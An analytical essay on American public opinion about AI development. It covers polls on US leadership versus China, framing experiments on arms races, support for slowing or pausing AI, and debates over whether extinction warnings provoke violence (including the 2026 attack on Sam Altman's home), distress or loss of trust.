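In the June survey, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The share who said it was extremely or very important was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. It was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats.

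RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) makes the public sound keener. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Of these, 37% gave it a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. The figures were almost identical when they rated how concerned they would be if China became the leader (38% and 72%).

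RAND overstates its survey result when it answers "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. Respondents could choose a rating of 10 without giving anything up, and the same person might also rate clean water or good schools a 10.

After adjusting for sex, education and age, RAND found that the more familiar people said they were with AI, the more important they thought American leadership was. Their concern about Chinese leadership hardly differed. RAND suggests that people who know AI want America to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while worry about China comes from broader attitudes toward the country. This is plausible, but people familiar with AI may also have read more about the race. If RAND is right, teaching people about AI won't make them less worried about China.

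The worry doesn't always affect what people do. RAND notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025.

Asking the same people to rate other goals helps show how much winning matters to them. The Associated Press and NORC did this in a poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said so about competing with China. Even if the second figure was only 45%, the two add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of adults must have given both goals a high rating.

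### Three articles about an arms race

People can consistently want both military strength and cooperation with a rival. During the Cold War, many Americans wanted a strong army and a treaty with the Soviet Union. Zhang and Dafoe tested whether different arguments about an AI arms race would push people toward military strength or cooperation.

All 2,000 participants in their 2018 survey read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter of them, chosen at random, read nothing else. The others also read one of three short articles:

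- One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo from a national security official who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- Another warned that both countries might rush to use military AI they couldn't control, and that accidents could escalate into nuclear war. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
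- The last gave the same warning in the same words but quoted Stephen Hawking. He said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but also that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

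| Article | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war, with Musk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Risk of war, with Hawking | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The article about staying ahead of China did not make people want more military AI, but the comparison group had also read that a race was beginning. The experiment therefore shows that an extra argument for winning had little effect on people who had just read about the race. It can't show whether mentioning the race at all changed what people wanted.

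Only the article with Musk's warning had a statistically significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it decreased agreement with military investment by 27%, which sounds as if more than a quarter of readers changed their minds. But the share who agreed fell by only 3 points. The 27% is almost certainly the relative fall in the average score, where "strongly agree" counts as 2, "strongly disagree" as −2 and a neutral answer as 0. Suppose people who said "I don't know" get the overall average, which is a common way to fill in missing answers. The average then falls from 0.613 without an article to 0.446 with Musk's warning, and

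(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 27%

The score fell by about 0.17 points on a scale that is 4 points wide. The percentage looks large because the average started close to zero. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.613 to 3.446, which is less than 5%.

Even this small effect is uncertain. With three articles and two policies, there were six comparisons, so even if no article had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test of significance. The article quoting Hawking also casts doubt on the effect, because it contained the same warning about nuclear war and had no effect, though perhaps his hopeful ending reassured people.

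The experiment's most useful result is that people's support for military investment barely predicted their support for cooperation. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always fell as support for the other rose. Among readers of Musk's warning it was −0.12, which is still very weak.

The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a web version of the study, concludes that people who warn about an arms race need to explain the trade-off. This assumes that the two policies conflict, but some people think a strong military makes a rival more willing to negotiate, so for them the policies go together. Others may just have agreed with both statements because each sounded reasonable.

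On average, participants gave the two countries a 48% chance of being able to cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values, and a 40% chance on preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy. They answered before ChatGPT came out and before the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, so Americans might respond differently today.

### What if another country builds the weapons?

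In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, asked 3,128 adults about developing AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that 39% supported it and 48% opposed it. When the pollsters added the condition that another country was developing such weapons, support rose to 53%, and strong support rose from 12% to 25%.

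Gallup asked people to imagine that a rival was building AI weapons, but didn't try to convince them that it was happening. The result therefore shows that some people think the right policy depends on what other countries do. It doesn't show how many people would believe a politician who said China was building the weapons, or how they would feel after hearing the arguments against.

Several countries are already developing military AI, so people who knew this had no reason to answer the two versions of the question differently. Some of the 14-point rise may come from people who hadn't thought about rivals until they read the question. If so, just mentioning a rival can change what people support.

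Answers like these could start an arms race or prevent one. Imagine two countries whose citizens all answer as Americans did, and whose governments do what most people want. If neither country is building the weapons, only 39% want to start, so neither does. If one country builds them, support in the other rises to 53%, and it builds them too. A false belief that the other country has started would have the same effect, which is the danger that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw in talk of a race. But a treaty with reliable inspections could keep public support, because people who want the weapons only in response to a rival would no longer have a reason to.

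Gallup's question is a poor guide to what people think about superintelligence, because a country can respond to an enemy's drones by building its own, but if MIRI is right, building a second superintelligence wouldn't protect anyone.

### Slower, but not stopped

In September 2026 Americans heard Coxon's warning and Trump's reply within days of each other. Polls followed from CBS News and AP-NORC. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% said too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54% said too quickly. Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI.

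A Quinnipiac University poll offered people four choices about what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, which leaves at most 23% for the other two choices. The poll also found that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it.

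The last question sets speed against safety, but most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Slower development isn't a sacrifice to them, and they may even see it as a benefit. To measure what people would give up for safety, a pollster has to mention something they want, such as new medicines or an advantage over China.

It also matters which alternatives people can choose from. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors a cautious approach to AI, polled 1,007 likely voters. One policy in the poll was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The results are in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026):

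| Choice | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |

Depending on their side, campaigners could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer a ban or that only 21% do. Both results make sense if most people want strict rules and will accept a ban only when the alternative is no rules.

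The AI Policy Institute also found that 82% agreed companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. No company can show this yet, so the policy would effectively ban superintelligence for now. Yet it got about four times as much support as the temporary ban did when people had to choose between that ban and safety standards. People may be more willing to forbid AI that is smarter than humans than AI that is better than today's. They may also dislike the word "ban", or find it easy to agree with a statement when they don't have to reject an alternative.

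An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found similar support for caution. Nearly three-quarters of American adults favored slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause until it is proven safe. Both organizations want stricter rules and chose the questions, but Quinnipiac and AP-NORC, which don't advocate for such rules, also found that most people want to go slower.

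### What changes when a question mentions China?

None of the questions in the last few paragraphs reminded people that China might pull ahead. Supporters of the race could argue that people would answer differently if reminded.

The most direct evidence on their side comes from an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, which divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority". In the poll, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The pollsters then had people consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and asked again. Support for limits fell to 50% and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, which cut the lead for limits from 47 points to 17.

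This before-and-after study had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers just to please the pollsters. In real life, they would also hear counterarguments. The 16-point fall in support for limits therefore more likely overstates the effect of race framing than understates it. Even after that fall, more people wanted limits than speed.

Other pollsters have put China directly into the question:

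- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports on a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to manage risks, and 2 in 10 favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.
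- In a poll that the AI Policy Institute ran in June 2024, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, according to Time.

Support for caution was as strong in the Fox News poll, which mentioned China, as in the Quinnipiac poll, which didn't. But the pollsters wrote very different questions, so comparing their totals can't isolate the effect of mentioning China. The wording often favored caution. For example, the "careful" option in the 2024 poll involved keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China could choose it for that reason.

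The Change Research question includes a real downside, the risk of losing America's lead, but it may be a smaller downside than it looks, because only 12% of respondents in the Pew survey believed America had a lead. A tougher question would describe how a Chinese lead might harm voters, such as by making the United States easier to attack. Trump and his allies would probably say that they mean this kind of harm when they talk about losing.

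Swartz also reports a March 2025 Change Research survey in which most voters wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development. Most also preferred stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive. As in 2018, people wanted both to beat China and to limit the danger.

Distrust of China may be harder for campaigners to overcome than the wish to win the race. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Only 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. Someone can accept that a race is dangerous and still reject a treaty because they expect China to cheat. Campaigners could answer this objection by explaining how inspectors would check data centers and chips. Calling AI a threat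 to everyone's life would not answer it, although it might lead people to think that China wants to survive too.

### Race framing against survival framing

Hawking's warning came closest to survival framing in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, but it was about civilization rather than the reader. The article warned of military AI that the two countries couldn't fully control, but the danger it described was an accidental escalation between them, not an AI system pursuing goals of its own. The pollsters also didn't compare the two framings by randomly showing some people a warning about the race and others a warning about their own survival. They measured opinions about speed, safety and China.

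An experiment could test this with four groups. One would read Trump's argument that America must stay ahead of China, another would read Hubinger's warning that AI could kill all humans, a third would read both, and the fourth would read something unrelated. The researchers would then ask all four groups whether the United States should slow down, both on its own and under an agreement with China.

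The people who read both messages would be the most informative, because voters rarely hear only one side. If Trump's argument persuades people who read it alone but not those who also read Hubinger's, then fear for their own lives is strong enough to cancel out fear of China. Fear of dying could also strengthen their fear of China, because someone who concludes that superintelligence is powerful enough to kill everyone might decide that China must not get it first.

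## What are the costs of telling people that AI may kill them?

Fear of superintelligence would hurt the campaigners who want a treaty if it made Americans more determined to build superintelligence before China does. Critics say that telling people AI may kill them can also inspire violence, make people despair and erode the public's trust. They made the accusation about violence most loudly in April 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

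### The attack on Altman's home

An FBI agent's affidavit, *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), gives the government's account. At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

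Police arrested him and found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document in three parts. One part discusses "our impending extinction". Another lists the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and says that if he is going to advocate killing, "I must lead by example". The third is a letter to Altman in case Altman survived.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder (Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). She also says that he has a history of autism and mental illness, and that prosecutors turned a vandalism case into an attempted murder case (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*).

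There is good evidence that he feared extinction from AI. Before the attack, he told the hosts of a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the man also mentioned to them "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

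He had also been in touch with two campaign groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years, but attended no events and had no role in the group. In one message he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban (The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026)). Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after the group told him it would.

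### Who blamed whom

Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, told "the doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without naming a side. Altman wrote that "words have power too" and referred to an "incendiary" article about him (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*). The article was a *New Yorker* profile about his honesty, not a warning about extinction.

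Others pointed to Altman's own statements. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that Altman and other AI chiefs had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. In 2015 he wrote that if humans are no longer the fittest species, "we may go away".

PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home and said the suspect had never been a member, Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he said that preventing radicalization required active effort, because people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action.

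PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to restrain them. This may be true in general, but it fits this case poorly because the suspect had already found a peaceful movement.

### Does the attack count against the warning?

Krishnan's accusation can mean that warnings about extinction helped cause the attack, that the warnings are false, or that people should stop making them. These claims need different evidence.

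The warnings probably influenced the attack, since the document found on the suspect is partly about extinction. Nobody can tell how much they mattered compared with his mental illness, or whether he would have become obsessed with something else without them.

The attack doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. A newspaper's accurate report that a factory is poisoning a river would still be accurate if a reader burned the factory down.

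Whether people should stop warning that AI may kill us depends on how much violence their silence would prevent and what harm it would do. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, the extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams (2026) argues that people who expect an apocalypse become more willing to take or support extreme action. Abrams gives the example of the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

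Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. That would be roughly 100 million adults, and almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the belief by itself very rarely leads to violence. But a message that reaches millions can still cause an attack if it drives just one person to violence. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt warned of this in December 2024 in Techdirt's *2024*, a critical review of that year's "AI panic".

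People also turn to violence over AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. Many of the strangers who cheered for Altman's attacker on Instagram seemed angry at billionaires. A campaign that talked about jobs and electricity bills instead of extinction would not necessarily provoke less violence.

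Some critics say that people who believe AI could cause human extinction and still condemn violence must be lying, because violence would be justified if they were right. Soares replied that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky distinguishes governments using force to enforce a law from individuals committing violence. He argues that stopping one company or researcher wouldn't change the course of AI, and that only an international treaty could. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, which appeared online before the attack, adds that violence would make companies treat worried employees as security threats. Coxon's employer could then have treated the resignation as a security threat.

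The sociologist Doug McAdam told CNN that radical outbursts in past movements have sometimes made moderates more credible. If so, violence doesn't always harm a cause, and campaigners need to condemn it because it is wrong, not only because it doesn't work.

### Warning without blaming

Speakers can lower the risk of violence without hiding how dangerous they think AI is. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz separates claims about cause and effect from moral accusations. He thinks people who believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence should say so. But he wants them to stop calling AI developers "evil" or "murderers", and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think these accusations are accurate.

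John Sherman describes extinction as the slaughter of the listener's family. The Center for AI Safety hired him, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips appeared in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Sherman regretted the words and said he had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

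Campaigners who follow Mowshowitz's advice and avoid blaming anybody may be safer but less effective, because in Social Change Lab's British experiment anger predicted action and fear didn't. A speaker can still direct anger at a decision, such as releasing a model without outside tests, and give people a lawful way to oppose it.

### Distress and fatalism

Fear can also harm people who would never hurt anyone. Weiss-Blatt writes that believing in an imminent apocalypse weakens people's ability to cope with anything else, and objects to some YouTube channels spreading such warnings to children. The worry is reasonable, but Weiss-Blatt gives no data on how common the distress is.

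There isn't much research on distress about AI. In 2024 Joud Alkhalifah and colleagues in Saudi Arabia published a survey of 300 people about existential anxiety and AI, in which 96% reported a fear of death and 93% reported anxiety about meaninglessness. Figures this high probably reflect the questions or the sample more than how anxious the public is. In the September Quinnipiac poll, a quarter of Americans were not so concerned or not at all concerned about AI threatening human survival.

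Researchers know much more about climate anxiety than about anxiety over AI. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. We can't tell from the survey whether warnings caused the distress. It could have come from floods and fires, or from anger at governments, since people who thought their government was failing tended to be more distressed.

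Distress doesn't always lead to giving up. In a 2022 study of 32 countries, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues found that people with more climate anxiety had worse mental well-being in 31 countries, but also did more for the environment in 24. They were more likely to engage in activism in only 12. These are correlations, and activism may cause anxiety as well as result from it.

Fear of AI may be harder to live with than fear of climate change, because someone worried about the climate can at least fly less or eat less meat, and there is no obvious equivalent for superintelligence. Fear is more likely to turn into avoidance when people can't act on it.

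Some people take a high probability of extinction as a reason to give up. But the value of acting depends on how much it lowers the risk, not on how high the risk already is, so giving up makes sense only if nothing can lower it. A treaty that cut the chance of extinction from 95% to 85% would save as many lives on average as one that cut it from 10% to zero.

The distress a warning causes isn't enough reason to withhold it. Doctors tell patients about dangerous illnesses, but they also explain the treatment and see how the patient takes the news. A speaker in a video can explain what to do, but can't see who is watching, and some viewers will be children or mentally ill.

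### Marketing or organized panic?

One criticism of warnings about AI is that they are marketing, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Another is that wealthy donors have organized a panic. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse people who warn about AI of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic.

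The warnings have wealthy backers. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, are among the AI safety movement's biggest donors and were also early investors in Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt puts the movement's total funding at $1.6 billion. That figure includes one cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, so it is a poor measure of what the movement has spent on persuading the public.

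The company's interests can't explain all the warnings, since Yudkowsky and ControlAI want to outlaw the product that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee behind *AI 2027*, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help the companies, but sees "a real risk" that many are too cozy with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Anthropic says that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

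The charge that these warnings are marketing is more plausible when made against executives. Altman published his warning in 2015, years before he had a chatbot to sell, which suggests that he meant it. But he also helped found OpenAI that year and argued for creating it partly on the grounds that AI was dangerous, so he could sincerely believe the warning and still profit from it.

Americans don't trust these executives much. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some, and 3% had a lot. Some of the 74% with little or no trust may doubt the executives' judgment, or their promises to keep AI safe, rather than the sincerity of their warnings. Someone could distrust Altman and conclude that the danger is even greater than he admits. Still, the poll is a reason for campaigners not to rely on him as a witness, as the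 conservative groups in Engagious' July tests also suggest.

A sincere speaker can also lose trust by relying on fear. Drew Spartz, who made the "murder" video, says that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". A story that helps viewers understand an argument respects their judgment more than one that just frightens them. Viewers who later feel tricked may dismiss the argument as well as the speaker.

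### What if the date passes?

Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, said he wasn't sure that we would "get out of this decade". If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2031, many people will conclude that both were wrong.

How much trust a speaker should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose you think it equally likely that a speaker is right or that there is no danger at all. If the speaker gave extinction by a certain date a probability of p, and humanity survives, the chance that the speaker was right falls from 50% to

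(1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Chance of extinction the speaker gave | Chance the speaker was right, after humanity survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

Hubinger, who said the risk was above 10%, should lose little credibility if nothing happens, while someone who was nearly certain should lose most of it. But few people will remember the number, and speakers may be blamed for a missed date even if they never gave one. One reader commented on Weiss-Blatt's article that people had predicted throughout 2023 that extinction would come in 2024. Another said a similar claim, that people had warned of doom within a year, was a straw man.

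False alarms can lead to deaths. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. People there had presumably learned to ignore the warnings. If the public came to see AI warnings as false alarms, it might ignore a much better-founded one later.

Warnings that prevent a disaster can look false too. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that would have misread the new date. Very little went wrong, and the same reader who remembered predictions for 2024 mocked people who credit the repairs for that. If governments stopped superintelligence, there would be no disaster to point to, and some people would say there had never been any danger.

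Leaving out the date invites the opposite complaint, that the warning can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and also object that they can find no standard argument to respond to. The three founded Mechanize, an AI start-up, so they have a stake in the debate. A speaker could meet both complaints by giving a probability for extinction along with predictions that people can check sooner, such as what AI agents will be able to do next year.

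### Do people who expect extinction have to say so?

The case for honesty holds whether or not the message persuades anyone, because AI companies are exposing people to a risk without asking them, and people can't object to a danger they haven't heard of. If an engineer thought a bridge was likely to collapse, we would expect the engineer to warn drivers, even if they preferred to hear about smaller problems like potholes.

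Abrams agrees that AI leaders must be open about the risks, but wants them to rely on "facts and not fear". This is good advice for someone who exaggerates, but less helpful to people who have concluded from the evidence that everyone may die, because that conclusion is itself frightening. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI publicly disagreed with a colleague's remarks about critics after the attack. He thought it was bad for public debate to suggest that critics shouldn't express their concerns.

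But a duty to speak openly doesn't require anyone to bring up extinction in every conversation or to describe it to a child in detail.

### Is it misleading to talk about jobs instead?

Sherman says extinction is his primary concern, but he now thinks that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The side roads are worries about children, jobs and data centers.

The best defense of this approach is that the harms are real and the people who suffer from them deserve allies. Parents who want safer chatbots benefit from a campaigner's help, whatever else the campaigner worries about. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks these harms share a cause, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires and executives have too much power. Political coalitions always include people who support the same law for different reasons. Sherman has also been open about his reasons,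 which he explained to a journalist.

The best objection is that audiences need to know a speaker's aim to judge the advice. Suppose a campaigner tells warehouse workers that a limit on computing power would protect their jobs, but supports it only because it might delay superintelligence. If the limit did nothing for the workers, the campaigner would have used them. The workers may also discover the real motive. Weiss-Blatt already accuses the wider movement of a "bait-and-switch", in which students come to help the poor and end up working on AI doom, and hidden motives would make this accusation much more convincing.

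The objection succeeds when the proposed remedy doesn't help with the harm the speaker describes, or when the speaker hides their main reason from someone who asks. It fails against a campaigner who asks for independent safety tests, which could protect teenagers now and catch more dangerous abilities later, if the campaigner also willingly admits to worrying about extinction. By this standard, Sherman's indirect appeals are honest if they lead to outcomes the audience wants.

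A movement that takes up everyone's concerns about AI may still be a mistake. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that such a movement will stop addressing extinction when it's time to write laws, and that popular causes such as halting data centers may not make good policy.

### The same tests for race framing

Talk of a race with China can also lead to violence. Kerry McInerney gives the example of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American killed during the panic over Japanese industry. His killing shows that hostility toward a foreign rival can fall on Americans who have nothing to do with it, even those with no roots in the rival country. McInerney warns that talk of an AI race could lead to attacks on Asian Americans, but doesn't measure whether it has.

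Such an attack wouldn't prove that China isn't racing, just as the attack on Altman's home doesn't prove that AI is safe. But speakers can reduce the danger by naming the Chinese government or a particular company instead of "the Chinese". Mowshowitz similarly wants people to describe what AI companies are doing without calling anyone a murderer.

The charge of marketing applies at least as strongly to race framing, because companies have used the race to ask for money, chips and looser rules. Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" should also have been easier to check than a forecast of extinction. Officials who sincerely fear Chinese domination have the same duty to say so as people who fear extinction, but a company that talks about China to get cheaper training data is using that fear for another purpose.

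Race framing may also make war more likely, by persuading each country that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Survival framing carries this danger too. In his TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky writes that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool", but he also wants countries to fear a broken moratorium more than a shooting war, and to put preventing extinction from AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange.
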